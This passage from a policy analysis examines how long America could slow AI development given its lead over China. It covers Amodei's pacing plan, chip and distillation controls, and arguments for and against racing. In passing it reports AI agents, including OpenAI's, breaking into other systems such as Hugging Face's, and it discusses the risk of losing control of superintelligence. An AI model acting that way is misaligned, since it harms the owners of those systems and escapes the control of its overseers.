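Suppose the leader is L months ahead, so that the rival needs L months to reach the leader's present level. Both normally advance at the same speed. Now the leader slows to a fraction s of that speed and the rival does not slow at all. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so:

time until the rival catches up = L ÷ (1 − s)

The delay is how much later the leader reaches a given level than it would have at full speed. It grows by 1 − s months every month as well, so by the time the rival catches up:

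delay = (1 − s) × L ÷ (1 − s) = L

The total delay equals the lead, however fast or slowly the leader spends it. For a lead of seven months:

| Leader's speed | Months until the rival catches up | Progress in that time, in months at full speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 | 0 | 7 months |
| Half speed | 14 | 7 | 7 months |
| Three quarters | 28 | 21 | 7 months |
| Nine tenths | 70 | 63 | 7 months |

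If the leader works at half speed, its seven-month lead lasts 14 months, and in that time it makes seven months of full-speed progress. Slowing down therefore adds seven months for safety work, the same as stopping completely. Varying the speed from month to month does not help, because each month of delay uses up a month of lead.

A sensible leader would not spend its whole lead on safety, because that would leave the two sides level, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least care. If the leader wants to be two months ahead when it builds the system that could cause a disaster, it can spend only five months of its seven-month lead.

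The limit changes if the rival changes speed. If Chinese developers advanced twice as fast, perhaps because their own AI was speeding up their research, they would close a seven-month gap in three and a half months while American developers stood still. If Chinese developers slowed to three quarters of their usual speed, American developers could move at half speed and stay ahead for 28 months, delaying their own progress by 14 months. They could also slow to three quarters speed themselves and keep their lead indefinitely. Chinese developers might well slow down if American ones did, since they would have less to copy.

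Besides delaying, a leader can use its lead to move computing power to safety research, as Aschenbrenner suggested. At IFP's exchange rate, laboratories that permanently gave half of their computing power to safety would fall back by one doubling and, as the formula predicts, reach each new level a little over three months late. But their safety researchers would have half of the chips for as long as the arrangement lasted, which would help them far more than a three-month pause. IFP's rate describes long-run growth, and a sudden shift might set the laboratories back further.

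### Is seven months enough?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

He thinks the same delay would have achieved little in 2023, because studying that year's models for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn much more from them. This is a good argument for saving a lead until the models are worth studying, but it also makes the slowdown easy to keep putting off, since next year's models will probably teach researchers more than this year's.

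Amodei wants an extra year or two. If China does not slow down, a seven-month lead falls five months short of one year, and a nine-month lead falls three months short. Even Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would only just cover that extra time, and America would have no lead left at the end. To delay by a year and still be seven months ahead, it would need to start 19 months ahead.

Controls on China could make up some of the difference. Even if the controls worked perfectly and America won back all the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation, its lead would grow to about 13.5 months. It could then delay by a year and finish only about six weeks ahead.

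The larger lead may also arrive after the danger it is supposed to provide time to deal with. The destructive swarm of AI agents that Amodei warned about in September might be only six to twelve months away, while Anthropic hopes to have its larger lead by 2028. If both timelines are right, America would have to slow down with roughly the lead it has now.

Amodei expects to get the year or two through coordination, which he says would let developers do the work without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. He does not claim that the American lead could provide all of that time.

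### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, as Anthropic has already agreed to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
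3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are complying.

The second step is necessary because the country can use its lead to slow down only if all its leading companies slow down. If Anthropic stops for two months while OpenAI continues, the American frontier keeps moving and Anthropic falls behind OpenAI. Competitors that agree to limit their progress could break antitrust law, so Amodei asks for a waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. He would prefer regulation because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate.

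The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that such rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new competitors, who could not afford to comply. This is a real drawback, and it would be larger if the rules covered every AI developer rather than only those at the frontier. But a slowdown produces the same delay whoever profits from it.

Amodei writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, so he wants to slow America down and lengthen its lead at the same time. He can have both only if something slows China too. America could develop AI at half speed and keep its lead if chip controls and action against distillation also halved China's speed, but that would be a very large effect for those measures to have.

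The third step could remove the limit, because the lead would not shrink if both countries slowed equally. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Amodei takes SALT, the American and Soviet agreements that limited nuclear missiles, as his model.

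The newspaper's columnist replies that a satellite can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether it is training a successor model or serving users. Even the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect from a distance. The columnist also complains that Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on incidents with Beijing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, so sharing evidence of danger might do more than Amodei's emphasis suggests. If that fails, chip controls could still slow the laggard's sprint.

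### From a plan to a law

In November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for American legislation with five principles. Two concern speed, with one limiting how fast AI may improve itself and the other covering pacing in general. The remaining three cover risk assessments, tests with audits, and evaluators inside the companies. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams. They would also have to meet set safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

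Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and China did not slow down, a seven-month lead would cover two or three waits. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. But if companies produce several new generations a year, the rule could use up the lead within about a year.

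Testing rules may improve safety less than they appear to. Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't evade. The major laboratories already test their models before release, so a law that only requires tests would change little if companies could go ahead despite bad results.

In thezvi's summary, Amodei gives three answers to the objection that slowing down would help China. America has other ways to restrain China, it must weigh the fear of China against the need for safety, and it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Thezvi agrees and would go further than Amodei on the size of the lead, partly from doubt that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If so, a leader that slowed down for longer than its lead allowed would end up level with China rather than behind it.

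Even a very long lead would not persuade Amodei to stop, because only one of his three reasons for rejecting a pause depends on China. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, since a clear answer would show how much of his reluctance a bigger lead could remove.

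Anthropic's conduct gives some idea of how long a company willing to slow down will delay. Its next model will begin training at least six weeks late, which Amodei called "very substantial", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. That may well be true for a company with close American rivals. If every American frontier company delayed by six weeks, they would use about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and one extra year would take almost nine such delays.

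### When would the lead be large enough?

Qian doubts that a longer lead would make Washington more willing to slow down. In December 2026 she argued that perceptions of China catching up have little to do with the measured gap. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet people keep describing China as closing in or even winning. She traces this partly to the shock of DeepSeek's R1, which left many Americans suspecting that the tests miss hidden Chinese strengths.

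She examines several of these supposed strengths and finds that none would matter much during a slowdown:

- **Talent.** Some famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as America, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
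- **Data.** Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries do most of their early training on the same, largely Western, internet.

People also point to fields where China may really be ahead, such as using AI across the economy. A longer American lead in frontier models would not end that worry, and there will always be some field where China is doing well. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Bauschard had raised the same problem in September, asking which capabilities America should lead in, by how much and for how long.

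This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a lead now and use it for safety later. Qian's list of proposed measures for widening the gap includes pushing American AI forward through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow. If America builds its lead this way but never judges the lead sufficient, it takes on the added risk without gaining the promised safety.

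Supporters of keeping a lead do give numbers. Amodei has spoken of using six months of a two-year lead for safety. Anthropic has a target lead of 12 to 24 months, but that target doesn't commit it to using the time for safety. Sacks's remark that every month counts, quoted by 80,000 Hours, rested on the lead being short. It implies that a month would matter less if the lead were longer, but he did not say how long it would have to be.

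Whether a leader would slow down for safety depends on whether extra months of lead become less valuable as the lead grows. They should for a leader who fears being overtaken, because the twentieth month protects against far less than the second. But a leader who wants the greatest possible advantage over China may value the twentieth month just as highly, and so would never find a good time to slow down.

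Qian shows that public alarm does not closely follow the measured gap, but she does not prove that no lead would ever be enough. America has never had a two-year lead over a serious Chinese competitor on which to test her claim. The pauses of 2026 don't settle the question either. American companies paused mostly after their own agents had broken into other people's systems, not because they had reached a comfortable lead.

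### Promising in advance to slow down

One answer to Qian is to decide in advance when to slow down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, researchers mainly from IFP, propose a way to do this in their guest post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would first specify how far the automation of AI research can go before it is likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work such as making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

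They also want to extend the American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks". Unlike the policies that worry Qian, their plan sets a purpose for the extra time and a date to start using it. But they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, particularly if the government regulates badly. They therefore recommend preparing now without committing to slow down, by giving officials a clearer view of automated research and developing technology to verify agreements.

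According to ChinaTalk, others, including the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought, have laid out how America might pace AI development. It sorts many proposals roughly into two groups. The first restricts what companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. The second lets companies keep building but makes them hold finished models back for longer. Holding models back gives testers more time but doesn't slow the growth of capability, so ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing.

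The choice of trigger decides whether "get ahead first" can still win the argument.

| What starts the slowdown | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A long enough lead | Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a significant lead | People can dispute the size of the lead |
| A dangerous capability | The thresholds that Fist and colleagues want | A rival may be close when a company reaches it |
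| Every powerful new model | The waiting period in Amodei's outline | It costs the same whether or not the model is dangerous |

A trigger based on the lead is the easiest to evade. If Congress required companies to slow down once America was eight months ahead, the rule would already apply by ChinaTalk's measure but not yet by Epoch's. A longer holding period would make evasion easier, because it would shorten the lead that Epoch measures even if the real lead stayed the same. Companies that did not want to slow down would also have a reason to exaggerate how close China was.

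A capability threshold avoids this dispute because it applies whatever China is doing. It protects safety when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to cut safety work. But it might also require America to slow down with almost no lead, and officials worried about China would then press to raise the threshold. The best time to agree on one is before anybody knows which company will reach it first or how close China will be.

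The promise must also be hard to withdraw. A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its firmer promise to pause. A law is harder to change, but a government that feared losing to China could suspend the law just when it was about to apply.

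## Can a country keep its lead without cutting safety?

A government would find it easier to keep a promise to slow down if it lost little by doing so. Some people argue that America can take more care and still stay ahead of China, either because precautions take little time or money or because its lead comes from chips and secrecy rather than haste.

### How much do safety rules cost?

In November 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated how much speed or money developers would give up by taking the precautions in the previous year's main safety bills. These bills required the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and warn the government about any that could.

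His estimate goes like this:

1. By his reckoning METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do the same work.
2. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for what campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.
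4. America had about ten times China's computing power. With training 2% more expensive, it could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

The arithmetic is right, since 10 ÷ 1.02 is 9.8. At his rate of one to two years of lead for ten times the computing power, the extra 2% converts into time:

lead lost = 1 to 2 years × log₁₀(1.02) = about 3 to 6 days

A few days hardly matter in a lead of seven months. Alexander's argument is weakest on delay, which he counts as a cost in money. A company can spend 2% more and still finish on the same day, but if a rule made every American laboratory wait three weeks for test results with nothing useful to do in the meantime, the lead would shrink by three weeks. The 1% figure also comes from informal conversations, so the true cost could easily be several times higher, though it would still be small.

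Some precautions could even lengthen the lead. Verifying chips' locations is on Alexander's list of future safety demands, and it also makes smuggling harder. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it had deployed technology to track its chips, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Alexander thinks some AI regulation is burdensome. Colorado's original AI law required any institution that used AI to make decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. The law covered schools, hospitals and small firms, which cannot absorb that burden as easily as a company spending billions on a training run. He thinks China hopes to win by applying AI more widely, so rules that discourage ordinary businesses from using it could set America back more than testing rules do.

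A week of testing is a small part of a seven-month lead over China but a large part of a two-week lead over Google, which may explain why OpenAI's testers complained of having only days. If a law made every American laboratory test for an extra week, none would fall behind the others, and the country would lose at most a week of its lead. Alexander's estimate is therefore a good argument for testing laws, even though it does not explain how companies behave without them.

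### Does safety stay cheap?

Alexander estimated the cost of disclosure and testing. By September 2026 Amodei was also asking companies to slow capability growth, because he feared that AI-driven research could advance faster than people could understand and control the results.

The table compares how much of its lead the United States would lose from each precaution if every American laboratory adopted it and China did not slow down. The first two rows use the exchange rates of Alexander and the think tank IFP.

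| Precaution | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to the cost of training | 3 to 6 days |
| Giving a quarter of computing power to safety research | 6 weeks to 3 months |
| Starting one training run six weeks late, as Anthropic plans to do | Up to 6 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a better one | Up to 2 or 3 months each time |
| The extra year or two that Amodei wants | 12 to 24 months |

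Limits on automated research are likely to slow laboratories more as automation improves. If AI doubled the speed of a laboratory's research, a laboratory that gave up this help for six months would make six months of progress, measured at the old speed, instead of twelve. If AI made research five times as fast, it would make six months of progress instead of thirty, and so lose two years.

A country loses little of its lead to precautions that run alongside research, but much more to precautions that consist of doing less research. Alexander doesn't claim otherwise, and he notes that most people who want a pause want one that binds China too.

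### What the American lead is made of

The other reply to the self-undermining argument is that America does not need to hurry, because its lead rests on things that Chinese developers can't easily get. On IFP's estimate, which ChinaTalk uses in a December 2026 analysis, America's 16-fold advantage in computing power gives it a lead of about 13 months, and distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of them. 80,000 Hours compares that gain to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The gap that Epoch AI measures averages seven months but has ranged from four to 14.

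Distillation can help followers so much because American laboratories now train their models with methods that take a lot of computing power, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. American companies use more than half of their computing power for such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can skip most of the failed attempts by training on the leader's finished answers.

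In the article's example, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek experiments of this kind. They show that distillation works, but a mathematics test is weak evidence of how many months a whole country gains from it.

ChinaTalk thinks China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one form of drafting. Seeing that something is possible also helps a follower. In a separate article, Epoch AI describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

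Other writers think copying matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) calls distillation useful but far from the main source of Chinese progress, and doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese laboratories much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined three Chinese developers' use of Claude for distillation and judged its effect very mixed. The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead is only three to six months partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. This would make the lead smaller than total computing power suggests even without copying.

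The disagreement extends to individual models. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 improved because it changed the model's design. The White House says Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories, according to an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk uses this breakdown to ask how Chinese AI would respond to its two kinds of slowdown, limits on what American laboratories can use and longer waits before release. It expects the limits to shrink the lead considerably but not end it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. By IFP's rate, American laboratories could give up three quarters of their computing power and still have four times as much as Chinese laboratories, an advantage of two doublings instead of four. If copying still closed half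 the gap, their lead would fall from 6.5 months to a little over three.

This calculation is less reliable for limits on automated research, because past growth in computing power is a poor guide to what automation will add. A Chinese lab that automated its research while American labs held back could gain ground quickly, though it would still need chips to run the experiments its AI designed.

Waiting longer before release would shrink the lead by less than the length of the wait. If American companies held their finished models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy during that time. ChinaTalk thinks the true gap would probably hold and might widen if copying American models now puts China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

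Delaying release therefore does most to protect the lead, but it does less to prevent loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still grading their work, so a later release date would not have stopped them. Limits on automated research are aimed at this danger, but they also raise the most concern about losing the lead. America could combine these limits with a longer release delay, as ChinaTalk suggests, so that the delay makes up for some of the lead lost to the limits.

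### Copying makes a lead last longer

In the simple calculation, a leader can delay by at most the length of its lead, because the rival keeps going at full speed. A rival that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. Suppose the leader slows to a fraction s of its usual speed, and a share d of that slowdown passes to the follower. Then:

follower's speed = 1 − d(1 − s)

lead lost each month = follower's speed − s = (1 − d)(1 − s)

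delay gained each month = 1 − s

Dividing the lead L by the amount lost each month gives the time until the follower catches up. Multiplying that time by the delay gained each month gives:

longest delay = L ÷ (1 − d)

For a lead of seven months:

| Share of the slowdown that passes to the follower (d) | Longest delay | Longest delay that leaves a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 5 months |
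| 0.25 | 9.3 months | 6.7 months |
| 0.42 | 12 months | 8.6 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 10 months |
| 0.71 | 24 months | 17 months |

America could take the extra year that Amodei wants, without any agreement, if its slowdown also delayed China by about 42% as much. Taking two extra years would require about 71%.

IFP's figures imply that d is 0.5 if copying always closes half the distance between what Chinese labs could build alone and what American labs have built. Chinese models would then sit at the midpoint, so when the American frontier slows, they slow by half as much.

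With IFP's figure of 6.5 months for the lead, a d of 0.5 gives a longest delay of 13 months, which is also the lead America would have from its chips if nobody copied. The two figures are equal because a follower that depends on copying can catch up with the leader but cannot pass it until the follower's own work reaches the same point. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

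Supporters of controls therefore cannot assume that a longer lead would allow a longer delay. If America stopped all copying, its lead would eventually grow to 13 months, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China, so the longest delay America could take without losing its lead would still be 13 months. Stopping copying would, however, leave America further ahead during the slowdown. After a six-month delay it would be seven months ahead, compared with three and a half if copying continued.

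Chip controls, by contrast, lengthen the 13-month lead. IFP estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting chips abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Mint. If the United States closed both channels and China found no substitute, China would keep about 55% of its computing power. The American advantage in computing power would grow from 16 times to about 29 times, adding nearly three months to the lead at IFP's rate.

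Copying also makes racing less useful. If half of any change in American speed passes to China, America has to get two months ahead of schedule to widen its lead by one month, and it still takes on all the safety risk of the extra speed. In the break-even calculation, racing would then raise the leader's chance of building first by less, so a smaller loss of care would cancel the benefit.

All of this depends on how much Chinese laboratories gain from copying. If Beren is right and they gain only, say, two months, a seven-month lead allows a delay of nine months, which is too short to include the extra year. The half-the-distance rule is also only a guess. If copying instead gives Chinese laboratories a fixed bonus of 6.5 months, they would draw level after a delay of 6.5 months and then stall. America would not be overtaken any sooner, but it would lose its lead much earlier.

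The share also differs between companies. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI division from distilling other companies' models because he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to go further. If America slowed down, the Chinese company most likely to overtake it would be one that had learned to develop its own models without relying on American ones.

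L is also hard to measure. The usual figure is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with how long Chinese models will take to reach today's frontier, which is the figure a slowdown depends on. If chip shortages halved the speed of Chinese development, Chinese models that are seven months behind by the usual measure would take 14 months to reach today's frontier.

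### Do the controls work?

The United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026. Earlier rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Since November 19, overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already renting to these companies have until February 17, 2027 to get permission.

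American companies tightened their defences at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are collecting it. ChinaTalk reports that, by Anthropic's early figures, these steps cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Hindustan Times puts the cost at 5 to 7% of Anthropic's revenue. These measures don't require faster development, but they reduce safety in another way, because outside researchers can no longer read a model's full reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

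Early signs suggest the measures are slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of defences against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months.

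Most of this comes from unnamed people who spoke within weeks of the new rule. Chinese companies have already started adapting. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says it performs like a model three or four times its size. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe. Mint adds that middlemen might find computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan, and that a large stock of Nvidia's H200 chips is reportedly in Hong Kong.

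Chinese developers will probably also keep copying American models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does not hide the code it writes or the tools it uses, so ChinaTalk expects copying to remain easiest in agentic coding, which may also be the most dangerous skill. CNAS (2026) adds that Chinese developers keep what they have learned from distilling each generation of American models, so controls imposed late cannot recover it.

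### Could controls make the rival stronger or more reckless?

Critics of chip controls argue that they push China to build its own supply. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told AI Proem that controls have led China to improve its chips, memory, software and data centres together, instead of only trying to match Nvidia. Zhang Yi, the founder of a Chinese research firm, told AFP that the new US rule could be "an accelerator" for Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

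Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. To protect domestic chipmakers, Beijing has also told Chinese companies to hold off buying H200 chips that Washington had approved. So China seems to want its own chips whether or not America sells it any, and the controls may only speed up an existing policy. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

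Curbs on distillation could backfire in a similar way. AI Under Heaven notes that the Soviet Union copied American chips one for one and so never caught up. If copying also keeps Chinese companies behind, curbs may force some of them to develop their own methods. They would probably lose time at first, so the curbs would help a leader who wants a slowdown soon more than one who wants to lead for decades.

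Controls may also make Chinese developers less careful. Mint reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A company that is running out of money and late with its next model has a strong reason to skip tests. This would raise the rival's risk in the break-even calculation, although a rival with fewer chips would also have a weaker model, which could do less harm.

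### Slowing down while pulling ahead

Amodei expects his measures against China to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, even though he also wants America to slow down. Strong enough controls might achieve both, but the two aims are harder to reconcile diplomatically, because he thinks pacing AI development worldwide will require China's cooperation.

In Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), Chinese technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to seek cooperation on pacing AI development while trying to widen the lead. China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote that a global safety framework "that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Experts interviewed by Qi (2026), in *US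 AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, went further, claiming that both Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are trying to contain China.

State media have an obvious interest in saying so, and Beijing would probably object to chip controls whatever reason Washington gave. But the suspicion has some basis, because American officials do use the same controls to pursue dominance. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American slowdown can't easily tell whether the controls are meant for safety or dominance.

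A growing lead could also frighten China into acting. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. This is speculative, but the danger would increase as the controls became more effective. In the two-country model, a longer lead also makes the laggard less willing to slow down, so controls that give America time for safety could make an agreement harder to reach.

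The two countries still have something to negotiate about. China Daily accepts that some of the risks are real and calls for cooperation where neither country can manage the consequences alone. In July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique, but that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They made no concrete commitments. Washington could test such offers by saying which controls it would relax in return for limits inspectors could check. Later that month, Bessent instead threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. The threat may deter some copying, but it gives Beijing no reason to think America would use a longer lead for safety.

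## Is racing still justified if the rival will race anyway?

Someone can accept that racing makes American developers less careful and still defend it. On this view, critics compare the race with a world in which nobody hurries, which isn't an available option. If America slows down, China will carry on and a less careful and more authoritarian country will lead, so some loss of American care is acceptable.

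The reply uses the right comparison, the same one as the break-even calculation. In that calculation, the leader can become somewhat less careful before racing does more harm than good. The disagreement is about how likely China is to build powerful AI first if America slows down, and how bad that would be.

### The case for accepting some danger

Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they give an example of why a government might do it. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and then either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that puts national survival first considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it would build superintelligence because 10% is the lower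 risk.

Supporters of racing can add that a narrow Chinese lead would not slow the race. America would rush to catch up, Chinese developers would rush to stay ahead, and neither would have time for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this, because the winner's level of caution depends on the size of the lead, not on who holds it. But by the same formula, a narrow American lead is just as dangerous. The argument gives a reason to seek a wide American lead, but not a lead of a few weeks.

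Another version of the argument concerns who would hold power. Goldstein and Salib (2025) reject it but summarise it fairly in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. It holds that whichever nation first builds AI smarter than people will dominate the world, possibly forever, and that the loser risks destruction in a one-sided war. For someone who believes this and fears Chinese rule, a shrinking safety gap is no reason to stop racing.

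### Slowing down without falling behind

All these arguments work well against a proposal that America stop by itself, but less well against a slowdown that uses up only part of its lead. America would still be ahead afterward, so the danger of a Chinese lead is no reason to reject such a slowdown.

A country that is unsure how large its lead is has good reason to keep a margin. That uncertainty doesn't justify going as fast as possible, because the country can still use the part of the lead it is confident about to slow down.

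### Does it matter who builds it?

The answer also depends on which outcomes count as terrible. Suppose China has a 50% chance of building superintelligence if America holds back, and no chance if America builds it first. The table gives the chance of a terrible outcome as judged by two people, one who counts only loss of control and one who considers Chinese domination equally bad. All the numbers are invented.

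| How hard the system is to control | America builds | America holds back, counting only loss of control | America holds back, counting Chinese domination too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually manageable (America fails 10% of the time, China 30%) | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| Hard (America fails 40%, China 60%) | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Nearly impossible (both fail 90%) | 90% | 45% | 50% |

If engineers can usually control the system, both people want America to build it. The main dangers are then misuse and tyranny, so who builds it matters a great deal.

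If nobody can control the AI, whoever builds it first loses. Both people want America to hold back in that case, even the one who fears Beijing as much as a loss of control, because there is still a chance that nobody will build it. They disagree only in the middle case, where America is more careful than China but not careful enough.

If rushing turned a manageable problem into a hard one, someone who counts only loss of control as a harm would have been right to race at first but not by the end. Someone who fears Chinese domination would still want to race, but would face a 40% chance of disaster instead of 10%.

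The result depends on the 50% figure. If China were certain to build superintelligence, holding back would gain nothing even in the last row, where the danger would be at least 90% either way.

Experts disagree about which row is closest to the truth. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI does or doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Meta is among the companies trying to build superintelligence. In November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

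### Do the racers' assumptions count against them?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race attractive also make it dangerous. To want a race to superintelligence, people must believe that the first owner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally and know this. Katzke and Futerman derive the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power from these same beliefs.

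The danger of war arises because superintelligence might be able to disarm a rival's nuclear forces. If Beijing expected America to succeed, it would have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this:

- China does not realise what superintelligence could do, in which case it is not racing and America has no reason to.
- America hides the project, which is unlikely given its size.
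- China thinks it could win, which requires a race so close that the safety margin disappears.

If Chinese spies can steal American AI research, China keeps up and America gains little by hurrying. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure about an attack. They expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, and find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power to stop apparently harmless work. They still think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Citing Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's 2025 paper, they add that a race would be dangerous even without superintelligence, because it would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

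The argument about control bears more directly on the safer-hands argument. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because otherwise other countries would keep up or intervene. But safety researchers are least likely to keep up when progress is that fast, so people who expect an American system to overpower every army on earth should also expect it to be unusually hard to control.

This doesn't apply to people who want a lead for ordinary reasons, such as exports or better conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that America can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

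Their point about concentrated power is an answer to people who race because they fear tyranny. A system that could defeat any foreign army could also overpower domestic institutions. A company, project leader or security agency that controlled it could ignore Congress and the courts, and a coup would be far easier. A race adds to the danger because the winner would have built the system quickly and secretly, without public debate.

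Someone who fears Beijing could reply that a risk of tyranny under an American winner is better than near-certain tyranny under the Chinese Communist Party. That is reasonable, but the risk still makes winning less valuable. If there were a 30% chance that an American victory ended in a tyranny as bad as Beijing's, racing would offer only 70% of the political benefit that its supporters claim. The benefit might also be brief, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, among others, think spies could soon wipe out a winner's advantage.

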